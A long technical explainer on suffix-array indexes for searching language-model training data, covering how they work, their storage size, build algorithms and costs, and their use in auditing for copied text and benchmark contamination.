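# Suffix-array indexes for searching the training data of language models: size, building cost, query speed and use in audits

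## What is a suffix array, and why use one to search training data?

A suffix array is a list of all the positions in a text, sorted by the text that begins at each position. With the text and this list, a computer can count and locate every occurrence of a phrase after looking at a few dozen places in the list. Udi Manber and Gene Myers described the structure in 1989, with genetic sequences in mind. In the 2020s, researchers began building suffix arrays over language models' training data, which now runs to trillions of words, to check what text a model could have been trained on.

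A corpus here is the collection of documents a model trains on, or a similar public collection. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and stores each token as a number. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, so "in the ocean" is a 3-gram if each word is one token. An exact match is an occurrence of the query with every token (in some systems, every byte) the same, so even a different capital letter or an extra comma prevents a match.

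Much of the auditing of training data consists of checking whether a string occurs in the corpus, how often, and in which documents. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has reproduced a newspaper article can search for a sentence from the chatbot's answer, and someone who suspects that a model was trained on the exam questions used to test it can search for those questions. Searching the corpus directly requires it to be open, and most corpora are closed. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) separates fully open models, whose developers publish the training data, from open-weight models, which come without the data, and proprietary models, which the public can use only through a website or a programming interface. For the last two kinds, an auditor has to search public text that resembles the hidden corpus. The obvious candidate is Common Crawl, a public archive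 of web pages that holds about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of text and supplies most of the text in open training sets.

### Why simpler methods fail

Training data is hard to search because there is so much of it. The Brown Corpus of 1967 had a million tokens, and Gigaword had four billion in 2011. FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, has 1.4 trillion, according to *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026). Liu reports that open training sets now typically hold between 3 and 15 trillion.

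The simplest way to find a string in a corpus is to read the whole corpus, which takes time proportional to its length. FineWeb-Edu fills 6.7 terabytes, and each solid-state drive in the server used for the experiments in *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) reads 6.7 gigabytes a second, so one pass at that rate would take about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. More drives would shorten the wait, but the whole corpus would still have to be read. Scanning is practical for a large batch of strings known in advance, because long-established algorithms, of which Aho–Corasick is the best known, can look for thousands of strings in the same pass. It is too slow for anyone who needs to see one answer before choosing the next query.

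A second method is to count every n-gram beforehand. For decades, builders of statistical language models made tables that listed each n-gram in a corpus with the number of times it occurred. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a table for 5-grams alone, over a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, would take up 28 terabytes, ten times the space of the tokens themselves at two bytes each. Builders limited the size of their tables by stopping at about n = 5 and often by keeping only the frequent n-grams. Such tables suit prediction but not auditing, because they leave out long, rare strings such as a sentence copied from one web page.

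Tables of counts for longer n-grams are larger, though a table for any single length has at most N entries for a corpus of N tokens. An auditor who does not know the length of the next query would need a table for every length. A document of m tokens contains about m²/2 n-grams of all lengths. Liu and colleagues used this to estimate that their 5 trillion tokens, spread over 6 billion documents, contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams. The estimate is a little high because it treats nearly all n-grams as distinct, and web pages often repeat one another, but no plausible correction would make the table small enough to be practical. A table of counts also would not show which documents a string came from.

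Most search engines use the third method, the inverted index. For each word, it stores a list of the documents that contain the word. The lecture course *Introduction to Information Retrieval* teaches it with the query "Brutus AND Caesar", for which the engine fetches the list for each name and keeps the documents that are on both. To search for a phrase, the lists must also record positions, so that the engine can check that the words are adjacent and in the right order.

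The work this takes depends on how common the words are. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts for "plastic bags floating in the ocean", the correct answer to a question in a science test for language models. In its collection of Reddit posts, "the" occurs 2.1 billion times, "in" 750 million times and "floating", the rarest of the six words, 976,575 times. The whole phrase occurs twice. An engine that starts from the rarest word must still check nearly a million candidates to find those two, and the number of candidates grows with the corpus. A phrase of only common words, such as "to be or not to be", takes more work because it has no rare word to start from.

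Some measured evidence of the slowdown comes from Yoneda and colleagues, who timed SoftMatcha, the inverted-index predecessor of their own system. Beyond a billion tokens, its search time rose almost in proportion to the size of the corpus, and it could not handle more than 50 billion tokens. But SoftMatcha also looks for words of similar meaning, so these timings don't isolate how an inverted index performs on exact phrases. Two earlier projects that put training data into Lucene, a widely used inverted-index library, also reported performance problems, but Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) point out in *InfiniSearch* that it is unclear how far hardware and running costs were to blame.

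The same paper has figures that favour the inverted index. On MS MARCO v2.1, a standard test collection for search engines, a Lucene index took 0.22 hours to build and 128 gigabytes to store, against 1.22 hours and 326 gigabytes for InfiniSearch, the suffix-array system. The median query took 0.39 seconds with Lucene and 32.7 seconds with InfiniSearch. The task was to find documents *about* a subject, though, and for each question InfiniSearch sends a pool of keyword queries to its suffix array and reads back tens of thousands of documents. An inverted index is probably the better choice for finding documents on a topic in a collection of that size. Suffix arrays are useful mainly for finding long exact strings and for searching very large corpora.

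### Building one by hand

Take the text "banana" and add an end mark, $, which occurs nowhere else and sorts before every letter. Number the characters from 0. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, so there are seven of them, from "banana$" at position 0 to "$" at position 6. Sorted as in a dictionary, they look like this:

| Row | Position in the text | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ |
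| 1 | 5 | a$ |
| 2 | 3 | ana$ |
| 3 | 1 | anana$ |
| 4 | 0 | banana$ |
| 5 | 4 | na$ |
| 6 | 2 | nana$ |

The middle column is the suffix array: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. It contains every position exactly once. The right-hand column is included only to help the reader. The computer stores just the numbers and looks up the letters in the original text when it needs them. This makes the method practical, because the suffixes of a trillion-token corpus, written out in full, would total about 5 × 10²³ tokens.

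A suffix array is built the same way from tokens as from letters, except that the suffixes are sorted numerically instead of alphabetically. This still works because any fixed order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other.

Each occurrence of "ana" in the text is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes next to each other, here in rows 2 and 3. Counting a string's occurrences therefore only requires finding the first and last rows of its block.

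### Searching it

Manber and Myers (1989), in *Suffix arrays*, find the two edges of the block by binary search, which is like looking up a word by opening a dictionary in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating with the half that remains. To find the first row for "ana", the computer starts in the middle, at row 3. The array gives position 1, and the text there begins with "ana", so the first match is row 3 or a row above it. The computer next checks row 1, "a$", which sorts before "ana", so the first match must be below row 1. Only row 2 is left to test, and it begins with "ana", so it is the first edge.

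For the last edge the computer starts again at row 3. It matches, so the edge is there or further down; row 4 begins "ban", which is too late in the alphabet. The last matching row is 3. The count is the last row minus the first, plus one: 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The array entries in those rows, 3 and 1, are the places where the string begins. (The two occurrences overlap, sharing an "a". A suffix array counts both.)

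The search also proves when a string is absent. The string "nab" would belong between row 5, "na$", and row 6, "nana$". The search for the first edge stops at row 6 and the search for the last edge at row 5, so the count is 5 − 6 + 1 = 0. These two neighbouring entries are enough to establish that "nab" occurs nowhere in the text, without checking the rest.

Each step halves the number of rows left to search, so the number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the length of the corpus. For a trillion tokens that is log₂(10¹²) ≈ 39.9, or about 40 comparisons for each edge of the block. Doubling the corpus adds one comparison, and going from the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to a corpus of 15 trillion adds three or four. The number of steps doesn't depend on how common the string is, because the computer looks only for the edges of the block. Counting the 2.1 billion occurrences of "the"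 on Reddit takes no more steps than counting two occurrences of a rare phrase. Listing the occurrences, however, takes time for each one listed.

In theory, longer queries take somewhat longer to search for. Each of the 40 comparisons may have to run through all P symbols of the query, so the worst case is about P × log₂N symbol comparisons. Manber and Myers reduced this to P + log₂(N − 1) by storing extra tables of how many opening symbols certain pairs of suffixes share, so that the search never rechecks query symbols it has already matched. For a query of 100 tokens and a trillion-token corpus, the worst case falls from about 4,000 comparisons to 140. The extra tables are as large as the suffix array. Liu and colleagues leave them out because their index stays on disk, where fetching a block of data takes much longer than comparing the symbols inside it.

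Answering the auditor's third question, about documents, also requires a small list of the positions where documents begin. Given the position of a match, a binary search of that list finds the document that contains it.

### From genetic sequences to training data

Manber and Myers wanted to replace the suffix tree, a branching diagram in which every path from the root spells out a piece of the text. Suffix trees were fast but used a lot of memory, which was the limiting factor at the time, and they wanted to search genetic sequences of a million symbols or more. On an English text of 100,000 characters, their suffix array needed 5 bytes per character, compared with 16.6 for the most compact tree. Running 100,000 searches took 9.5 seconds with the array and 22.4 with the tree, but building the array took 28.3 seconds, compared with 5.3 for the tree. They also reported that the University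 of Waterloo's project to computerise the *Oxford English Dictionary* had already been using the basic idea.

Language researchers tried suffix arrays for counting n-grams of any length as early as 2010, on corpora far smaller than the training data of large models, and moved to that training data in the 2020s. Katherine Lee and colleagues wrote suffix-array code in 2022 to find duplicated passages. The ROOTS Search Tool, for the training data of the BLOOM model, followed in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, credits it and a sister tool, GAIA Search, with establishing the practice of querying such corpora for transparency. Also in 2023, Vu and colleagues indexed the public part of the training data of OPT, a model from Meta. They judged plain suffix arrays impractical for large data and used a compressed kind, on eleven collections totaling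 about 940 gigabytes of raw text.

A year later Liu and colleagues showed that a plain suffix array was practical if it stayed on disk. Their system, infini-gram, adapted Lee's code and covered 5 trillion tokens. They built it mainly to revive the n-gram language model, not for auditing. Such a model counts how often the preceding words occur in the corpus and how often a given token follows them, then divides the second count by the first to get that token's probability. With no limit on the number of preceding words, the method gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% when it used only 5-grams. The part that became widely used was the counting engine, which according to Liu had answered over 800 million queries through its public API by October 2025.

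Most later systems keep the sorted order but change how it is built, stored or used. OLMoTrace (2025) matches a model's whole response against its training data, and infini-gram mini (2025) compresses the index to cover much larger collections. Three systems followed in 2026. SoftMatcha 2 also finds near matches, Cascade builds the array on a graphics processor, and InfiniSearch uses infini-gram to look for documents by subject.

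## What does the index store, and how large is it?

Infini-gram stores its index as a few ordinary files on disk. Most of the space is taken up by the token array, which is the whole corpus written as token IDs, and the suffix array. Each token takes two bytes in the token array and five in the suffix array, so a corpus of N tokens needs about 7N bytes. OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index.

### The files

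Liu and colleagues store the corpus as one long sequence of two-byte token numbers. Two bytes can hold 65,536 values, which is more than enough for the 32,000 entries in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. Most of infini-gram's public indexes use that vocabulary. Documents are separated by the two bytes `\xff\xff`, the largest value that fits, which no token uses. This separator stops a search from matching text that runs from the end of one document into the start of the next.

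Take a corpus of two documents, "natural language processing" and "natural language". Llama 2's numbers for the three words are 5613, 4086 and 9068, and the files would look like this:

| File | Contents | Size in a large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Token array | 5613, 4086, 9068, 65535, 5613, 4086 | 2 bytes per token |
| Suffix array | 10, 2, 8, 0, 4, 6 | 5 bytes per token |
| Document offsets | 0, 8 | one entry per document |
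| Metadata | each document's ID, source and web address | one line of text per document |
| Metadata offsets | where each of those lines begins | one entry per document |

Each entry in the suffix array is a pointer, stored as a byte offset from the start of the token array, so the second token is at 2 and the third at 4. Sorting by token number puts the two suffixes that begin with "language" first (offsets 10 and 2), then the two that begin with "natural" (8 and 0). A search for "natural language" therefore finds the entries 8 and 0. To identify the documents that contain these matches, the software looks up their offsets in the list of document offsets and then fetches the matching lines of metadata.

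The list of document offsets lets the software find where a match's document starts and ends without reading outwards to a separator on each side. Liu and colleagues found documents as long as 20 million tokens, so without the list, showing where one match came from could mean reading 40 megabytes. For RedPajama, an open training set of 1.4 trillion tokens and 931 million documents, the list would take less than 5 gigabytes at five bytes per offset, compared with nearly 10 terabytes for the two arrays.

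Infini-gram lists only the N positions in the 2N-byte token array where a token starts, although a suffix could in principle start at any byte. A suffix that started halfway through a token would pair, for example, the second byte of the token "natural" with the first byte of "language", and those two bytes would form the number of an unrelated token or of none. A search over such suffixes could report matches that aren't in the text. Including them would also double the number of pointers and increase the size of the index from 7N bytes to 12N.

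### How wide a pointer has to be

A pointer has to be wide enough to hold the largest offset in the token array. The array is 2N bytes long, so this takes log₂(2N) bits. Dividing by 8 and rounding up gives the width in bytes:

⌈log₂(2N) / 8⌉

For 350 billion tokens, about a quarter of RedPajama, log₂(7 × 10¹¹) is 39.3 bits, or 4.9 bytes, which rounds up to five.

Five bytes are 40 bits and can distinguish 2⁴⁰ offsets, about 1.1 trillion. At two bytes per token that covers 2³⁹ tokens, or about 550 billion. Four bytes run out at 2³¹ tokens, about 2.1 billion, so every corpus between those two sizes gets five-byte pointers. The guide to building an index, infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets*, gives 2³⁹ tokens as the limit and rounds it to 500 billion. Anyone with a larger corpus has to split it into shards, each with its own two arrays and with offsets that start again from zero. (The computer's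 memory often forces smaller shards than the pointers would.)

Splitting a corpus at document boundaries loses no matches. The software searches every shard and adds up the counts. Counts from separate indexes can also be added, provided that the indexes use the same tokenizer and don't overlap. This saves a lot of disk space when models share training text. OLMoTrace covers three models from the Allen Institute for AI that share 4.58 trillion tokens of training text and differ only within the last 35 billion or so. They need one large index for the shared part and a further 0.29 terabytes for each model. Subtracting the count in one part of a corpus from the count in the whole gives the count in the rest.

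Using six-byte pointers instead of five-byte ones would add one byte per token, but pointer size would no longer require shards. Six bytes can address 140 trillion tokens, more than any open training set contains. tokengrams, another open-source package for counting n-grams, uses an eight-byte pointer for each two-byte token. Processors handle eight-byte numbers directly, whereas software has to unpack five-byte ones, but the index then takes 10 bytes per token, or 14 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens.

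Each Infini-gram pointer stores a byte offset, and every token starts at an even offset, so the pointer's last bit is always zero. If the pointers stored token positions instead, the same five bytes could address 1.1 trillion tokens.

### Two sizes worked out

For RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, 7N is 9.8 terabytes, with 2.8 for the tokens and 7 for the pointers. The download list in infini-gram's *Python Package* gives the size of the finished index as 8.9 tebibytes, which is also 9.8 terabytes.

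The same list includes an index small enough to test the formula for pointer width. It covers the validation set of the Pile, an older open training set, which has 394 million tokens. Four-byte pointers should be enough for a set this small, so the index should take 6N bytes, or 2.4 gigabytes. The listed size is 2.5 gigabytes, which is closer to that figure than to the 2.8 gigabytes that five-byte pointers would require.

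The 7N formula underestimates the index size for OLMo 2, one of the Allen Institute's models. Its training data comes to 4.61 trillion tokens, for which 7N gives 32.3 terabytes. The three parts of its index add up to about 38.5 terabytes in the download list, nearly a fifth more. The difference, about 2,000 bytes for each of the 3.16 billion documents, is probably metadata. Liu and colleagues called metadata negligible in 2024, and the RedPajama index supports this, but 2,000 bytes per document is far more than an ID and a web address need. The index of Dolma 1.7, another open corpus, also exceeds 7N, by about 1,100 bytes per document.

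The index needs at least 7N bytes of disk space. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system that keeps the OLMo 2 index, in 12 shards, on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. The index would not have fit on 32.3 terabytes, the size given by 7N. The 7N bytes include a full copy of the corpus, stored as the token array, so searching doesn't require the original text files.

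### When the vocabulary is too large

Infini-gram comes with the GPT-2, Llama 2 and OLMo tokenizers. A user with a different tokenizer has to add it to the code, and its vocabulary can have at most 65,535 entries, according to the guide. This is one less than the 65,536 values two bytes can represent, because the document separator uses the last value.

Two bytes are too few to identify every token in a larger vocabulary, and the next width that processors handle directly is four bytes. The token array then takes 4N bytes and the whole index 9N, which for 1.4 trillion tokens is 12.6 terabytes instead of 9.8. Because the offsets now run up to 4N, a five-byte pointer can address only 275 billion tokens, half as many as before. Three-byte tokens would keep the index to 8N bytes and allow almost 17 million vocabulary entries, but software would have to unpack them.

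A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which offsets part of the extra storage. The list of public indexes includes one sample of Dolma twice, with different tokenizers. Llama 2's tokenizer produces 9.18 billion tokens and a 62-gibibyte index. OLMo's tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary whose token IDs still fit in two bytes, produces 8.04 billion tokens, or 12% fewer, and a 53-gibibyte index. A new vocabulary that raised storage from seven bytes per token to nine would have to reduce the number of tokens by 22% to keep the index the same size.

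The Allen Institute worked around this limit for OLMoTrace. According to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline*, part of the documentation for a library that trains language models, the institute publishes OLMo's training data as files of four-byte tokens. Infini-gram can't use those files as they are, so OLMoTrace's developers tokenized the text again with Llama 2's tokenizer. The system also tokenizes each response this way before searching for it. This works even if the audited model uses a different tokenizer, because a text search only requires the query and the corpus to go through the same one.

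The tokenizer matters for comparing the index's next-token predictions with a model's. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues had to build three versions of their indexes of the Pile and RedPajama, one for each tokenizer used by the models they tested. Each version needs its own 7N bytes.

### Tokens or bytes

An index can also skip the tokenizer. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the raw bytes of the text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, which uses one byte for each unaccented English letter and two to four for most other characters. It separates documents with the byte `\xff`, which never occurs in UTF-8.

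A plain suffix array takes a lot of space because it needs a pointer for every byte of text. The phrase "natural language processing", for example, takes 27 bytes for the text and 135 for the pointers, or 162 in total. Infini-gram stores the same phrase as three tokens, which take 21 bytes including pointers.

Those words are common and take one token each, so the average saving is smaller. DCLM-baseline, the collection of filtered web pages that makes up most of OLMo 2's training data, has 16.7 terabytes of text and 4.34 trillion Llama 2 tokens, or 3.8 bytes of text per token. For every 3.8 bytes of text, a byte index needs 23 bytes and a token index needs 7, so tokenizing makes the index about 3.3 times smaller. Xu and colleagues do not need this saving because they compress the index, and they say that tokenizing the text first would not improve the compression. Skipping tokenization also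 saves them time.

In return, they allow more freedom in what a query can match. Infini-gram finds a string only where its tokens match those of the corpus. *API Endpoint*, the guide to infini-gram's public query service, says that a search for "a" counts only the token for "a" with a space in front, not every letter a. Similarly, a search for "natural language process" misses "natural language processing", because "processing" is a single token, different from the one that ends the query.

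Spaces also affect the counts, because Llama 2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word itself. "University" after a space and "University" after an opening bracket are therefore different tokens. The guide's example query, "University of Washington", returns 2,349,754 occurrences in RedPajama, which presumably excludes those where the name comes straight after a bracket or at the start of a new line. The service also accepts token numbers, so an auditor who knows these occurrences are missing can search for them directly.

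A byte index finds all of these, but it also finds "cat" inside "concatenate", so its counts for short words can be much too high. The choice of index matters most for names, single words and fragments, whose counts aren't comparable between the two kinds of index. It hardly matters for a sentence copied from a newspaper, because only the two ends of the query are affected.

If a search of a token index returns a count of zero, the same characters may still be in the data, split into different tokens from those in the query, whereas a count of zero in a byte index means that the characters themselves are absent.

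### Why the published multipliers disagree

A storage multiplier is the size of the index divided by the size of the text. Liu and colleagues give a multiplier of 3.5 for infini-gram. Xu and colleagues, one of whom built infini-gram, give 6, but the two papers use different denominators.

The multiplier of 3.5 is 7 bytes of index per token divided by the 2 bytes that store the token. Liu's dissertation says it holds when the corpus is stored as tokens. Few people keep a corpus in that form, and the original text is larger. The multiplier of 6 is for a suffix array over raw bytes, which needs one byte for each byte of text and five for its pointer. Xu and colleagues list 6 as infini-gram's multiplier for 12 terabytes of text, which would make the index 72 terabytes. But infini-gram indexes tokens, and its 5 trillion tokens take 35 terabytes at 7 bytes each, or about 3 times the size of the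 raw text.

Even 3 looks too high. Twelve terabytes spread over 5 trillion tokens is 2.4 bytes of text per token, compared with 3.8 in DCLM-baseline and 3.4 in the Pile. The 12 terabytes probably don't cover all the text behind those 5 trillion tokens. DCLM-baseline makes a better test, because both teams indexed it. Leaving metadata aside, the sizes are:

| Index of DCLM-baseline | Size | Divided by the tokenized corpus (8.7 TB) | Divided by the raw text (16.7 TB) |
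|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array over tokens (infini-gram) | 30.4 TB | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Suffix array over raw bytes (calculated) | 100 TB | 11.5 | 6 |
| Compressed index over raw bytes (infini-gram mini) | 7.5 TB | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The same calculation for the Pile gives infini-gram a multiplier of 2.1 over raw text. For mostly English text, twice the size of the raw text is a better estimate of the index's size than any of the published figures. Xu and colleagues list a multiplier of about 2 for an index built with ElasticSearch, a commercial search engine, and 29 for a suffix automaton, a relative of the suffix tree. By their figures, infini-gram's suffix array takes three times as much space as the ElasticSearch index, but when measured against raw text, the two are about the same size.

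Claims about how much space compression saves depend on the same choice. Xu and colleagues say their index is 7% of the size of a suffix array, a fourteenfold saving, but that compares it with a 100-terabyte suffix array that nobody built. Their index is 25% of the size of infini-gram's actual index of DCLM-baseline, which is a fourfold saving. Liu's dissertation gives a twelvefold saving. His blog post *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) gives "up to 27x". Dividing 7 by 0.26, the smallest multiplier that Xu and colleagues think their method could reach, gives about 27. If the figure came from this calculation, it divides bytes per token by bytes per byte of text, so the units don't match.

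The post also estimates that storing a suffix array for Common Crawl's petabyte of text would cost $560,000 a month. This figure equals seven petabytes at $80 per terabyte, Amazon's list price for the type of disk infini-gram uses, so the estimate seems to multiply the size of the raw text by the same 7. An index twice the size of the raw text would cost about $160,000 a month. The actual cost would probably be somewhat higher, because Common Crawl contains many languages that Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into shorter pieces than English.

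## How is the index built on ordinary processors, and what does that cost?

Infini-gram's build code began as a tool for removing repeated text from training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English datasets for repetition. One was C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from Common Crawl. A 61-word sentence of garbled advice about wedding design occurs 61,036 times in C4's training text and 61 times in its validation text, which is supposed to test a model on material it has not seen.

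Repetition of this kind affects what a model generates. Lee and colleagues trained one model on C4 and another on a copy without the repeated passages, then generated 100,000 passages from each with no prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the first model's tokens fell within runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training text, compared with 0.14% of the second model's.

Removing the repeats meant finding every string of 50 or more tokens that occurred more than once, without knowing any of the strings in advance. Comparing every pair of documents would take time proportional to the square of the number of documents. In a suffix array, suffixes that begin with the same passage are next to each other, like "ana$" and "anana$" in rows 2 and 3 of the "banana" array, so one pass comparing each entry with the next finds every repeat.

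In C4, 7.2% of the tokens belonged to repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, and in RealNews, a collection of news articles, 19.4% did. The makers of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, but Lee and colleagues found no accidental matches when they read through those of 25 tokens. They then doubled that length to 50 to be safe.

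### Sorting in linear time

Most of the work is sorting the suffixes to build the array, and finding the repeats afterwards is quick. An ordinary sort of N suffixes takes about N × log₂N comparisons, or about 40 per suffix for a trillion tokens, and each comparison may have to read a long stretch of text that the two suffixes share.

SA-IS (suffix array by induced sorting), which Ge Nong, Sen Zhang and Wai Hong Chan published in 2009, avoids most of these comparisons. It uses the fact that every suffix is one symbol followed by another suffix. If a computer has already sorted "a$" and "ana$", it can put "na$" and "nana$" in the same order, because both start with n.

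The algorithm therefore sorts a small set of suffixes first and derives the order of the rest from them. A suffix belongs to this set if it sorts before the suffixes that start one position earlier and one position later in the text. In "banana$" these are the suffixes at positions 1 and 3, and the end mark at position 6 is always included. Their sorted order is 6, 3, 1.

The computer then reserves rows for each first letter: row 0 for $, rows 1 to 3 for a, row 4 for b, and rows 5 and 6 for n. It writes the sorted set into the last rows for each letter, so 6 goes in row 0, and 3 and 1 go in rows 2 and 3. Next it works down the rows. At each one it steps back one position in the text and, if that position has no row yet, writes it in the first free row for its letter:

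- Row 0 holds 6, so position 5, an a, goes in row 1.
- Row 1 now holds 5, so position 4, an n, goes in row 5.
- Row 2 holds 3, so position 2, an n, goes in row 6.
- Row 3 holds 1, so position 0, the b, goes in row 4.

The rows now hold 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, which is the finished suffix array. Most texts also need a second pass, from the bottom up, to place the suffixes that the first pass can't.

Two neighbouring positions can never both be in the starting set, so the set contains at most about half of the text's positions. To sort the set, the computer replaces the short stretch of text from each of these positions to the next with a number. If some stretches are identical, it applies the method again to this shorter text of numbers. The total work is proportional to N + N/2 + N/4 and so on, which is less than 2N.

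The number of steps in SA-IS therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, but the steps also get slower as the text grows. Each step writes to an unpredictable row of a very large array, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Each placement also depends on earlier ones, which makes the work hard to divide among processors.

Khan and Pandey measured the slowdown with libsais, a version of SA-IS that runs on many processor cores at once. It sorted 16 to 18 million tokens a second on samples of C4 with up to 32 billion tokens. At 64 billion tokens, the data no longer fitted in the memory attached to one of the server's two processors, and the rate fell to 6.4 million, so doubling the text made the build take about five times as long. At 128 billion tokens, libsais ran out of memory, because it needs more than 10 bytes per token and the server had one terabyte.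 The build was also slower with 128 threads than with 64.

### Sorting in blocks

Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by cutting the text into blocks. They spread the blocks over the machine's cores, ran SA-IS on each one separately, and then merged the sorted lists.

Lee and colleagues extend each block with the opening of the next one before sorting, because cutting the text can change the order of its suffixes. For example, if the text "abad" is cut after the third letter, the suffix "a" at position 2 sorts before "aba" at position 0. In the full text, those two suffixes are "ad" and "abad", and "abad" sorts first. The extension has to be longer than the longest string that occurs twice, so that every comparison reaches a difference before the extended block ends. After sorting, the software discards the entries for the extension.

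To merge the lists, the computer compares the first remaining entry of each, moves the one that sorts first to the finished array, and repeats. Keeping the candidates in a heap, a partly sorted structure with the smallest item on top, cuts the number of comparisons per entry to about log₂K for K blocks, or 7 for 96 blocks. Several threads can merge at once if each takes a different range of the final order. (Infini-gram's merge compares raw bytes, and the token array stores the lower byte of each token first. The order on disk therefore differs from the numerical order used in the earlier two-document example, which doesn't affect the counts.)

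The merge takes time proportional to N × m × log₂K, where m is the average length of text that two compared suffixes share. Lee and colleagues argue that m stays bounded as a dataset grows, because no shared string is longer than the longest document, so the method's running time is effectively linear. Khan and Pandey's timings of infini-gram partly support this. On C4, its rate fell from 56 million tokens a second at 16 billion tokens to about 31 million at 64 billion, then stayed at about that level up to the full 198 billion.

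Lee and colleagues built the array for C4 in just under 12 hours, or about 1,000 CPU-hours, using 96 cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. Their version of C4 had 360 million documents averaging 486 tokens, or 175 billion tokens in total, so the build processed about 4 million tokens a second. Removing the duplicates took less than an hour more. They considered this negligible next to training, which took 131 hours on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

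### Memory and shards

Both the sorting and the merging read the text at scattered positions, so the text has to be in memory. Khan and Pandey's server can do 2.1 billion random reads a second from memory, but only 870,000 from each of its two solid-state drives. If building RedPajama's index took only one random read per token, the 1.4 trillion reads would take 11 minutes from memory and more than nine days from the two drives together. The actual build needs several reads per token. The suffix arrays can stay on disk during the merge because the software reads each of them from start to finish.

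A corpus too large for memory has to be split into shards. infini-gram's build guide advises keeping each shard's token array to 80% of memory. At two bytes per token, a machine with 1 TiB of memory can then process 440 billion tokens at a time and needs at least four shards for RedPajama. A machine with 64 GiB can process 27 billion and needs 51. Liu and colleagues used eight shards for RedPajama in their query tests. The build also needs about 12 bytes of temporary disk space for each token in a shard. For an eighth of RedPajama, this is 2.1 terabytes, in addition to the original files and the 9.8 terabytes of the finished index.

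Sharding also avoids rebuilding the whole index when a corpus changes, because counts from separate indexes can be added. Liu and colleagues reached 5 trillion tokens by indexing Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion) separately, without sorting them together. An owner who adds documents to a corpus can index only the new ones. To remove documents, the owner can index them separately and subtract their counts, although a list of matches would still include them unless the software filtered them out.

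But these four collections overlap, so adding up their counts can give too high a total. Liu and colleagues list 365 million documents from C4 in their breakdown of RedPajama, about as many as in the whole English C4. A sentence that occurs once in C4 can therefore count twice in the combined total.

Sharding can cause a search for duplicates to miss some, because the search compares neighbouring entries within a single array. If two copies of a passage are in different shards, their entries are never neighbours. Counting a known string avoids this problem because the software can look the string up in every shard.

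If documents are assigned to S shards at random, the two copies of a passage end up in the same shard with probability 1/S. With eight shards, the search would miss seven out of eight passages that occur exactly twice. Such pairs are probably common. When Lee and colleagues used another method to group near-identical documents in C4, most of the groups, 1.8 million of them, had just two members. The wedding sentence, which has 61,036 copies, would be found in every shard, but removing repeats within each shard would still leave eight copies.

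### The published cost and a newer measurement

Liu and colleagues built RedPajama's suffix array in about 48 hours on one server with 128 CPUs and 1 TiB of memory. That is about 6,144 CPU-hours and about 8.1 million tokens a second.

Khan and Pandey timed a 2025 version of the same software on their own server, which has 128 cores and a terabyte of memory. They measured the time from when the software began reading the token array until the index was on disk. The last column of the table shows how long 1.4 trillion tokens would take at each rate.

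| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Build time (minutes) | Tokens per second (millions) | Hours for 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 8 | 3 | 49 | 8 |
| arXiv papers | 30 | 13 | 39 | 10 |
| Stack Exchange | 22 | 10 | 37 | 11 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 12 | 34 | 12 |
| C4 | 198 | 104 | 32 | 12 |
| The Pile | 238 | 134 | 30 | 13 |
| GitHub code | 64 | 113 | 9.5 | 41 |

Even at the rate for code, the slowest of the seven, indexing 1.4 trillion tokens would take less than 48 hours. Five of these corpora (arXiv, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, C4 and GitHub) are also in RedPajama, which allows a closer estimate. They account for 338 billion of its tokens and took 4.2 hours in total. Most of the rest is web text, and at C4's rate the remaining 1.06 trillion tokens would take 9.3 hours. The whole build would then take about 13.5 hours, or 1,700 CPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the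 published figure.

It isn't clear why the two figures are so far apart. Liu and colleagues used an earlier version of the code on a different machine, and their 48 hours may include tokenizing the text, which Khan and Pandey left out. For someone planning a build today, 14 hours plus tokenizing time is probably the better guide. As a rough estimate, the rental bill would be 14 times the hourly price of a 128-CPU server with 1 TiB of memory, or 48 times that price using the older figure. Disk rental is extra and continues for as long as the index is in use.

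Khan and Pandey's own system, Cascade, which sorts on a graphics processor, was 3 to 8 times faster than infini-gram on these corpora.

### Why code takes longer

The GitHub files have a third as many tokens as C4 but took longer to index because of the m in the formula for the merge. The computer can order two unrelated passages almost at once, since they usually differ within a few tokens, but copied passages take much longer.

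Suppose a file of 10,000 tokens occurs twice, with the copies in different blocks. To order the two suffixes that begin at the first token, the merge has to compare all 10,000 tokens before it finds a difference. The pair that begins at the second token takes 9,999 comparisons, the next pair 9,998, and so on. Ordering all 20,000 suffixes takes about 50 million token comparisons.

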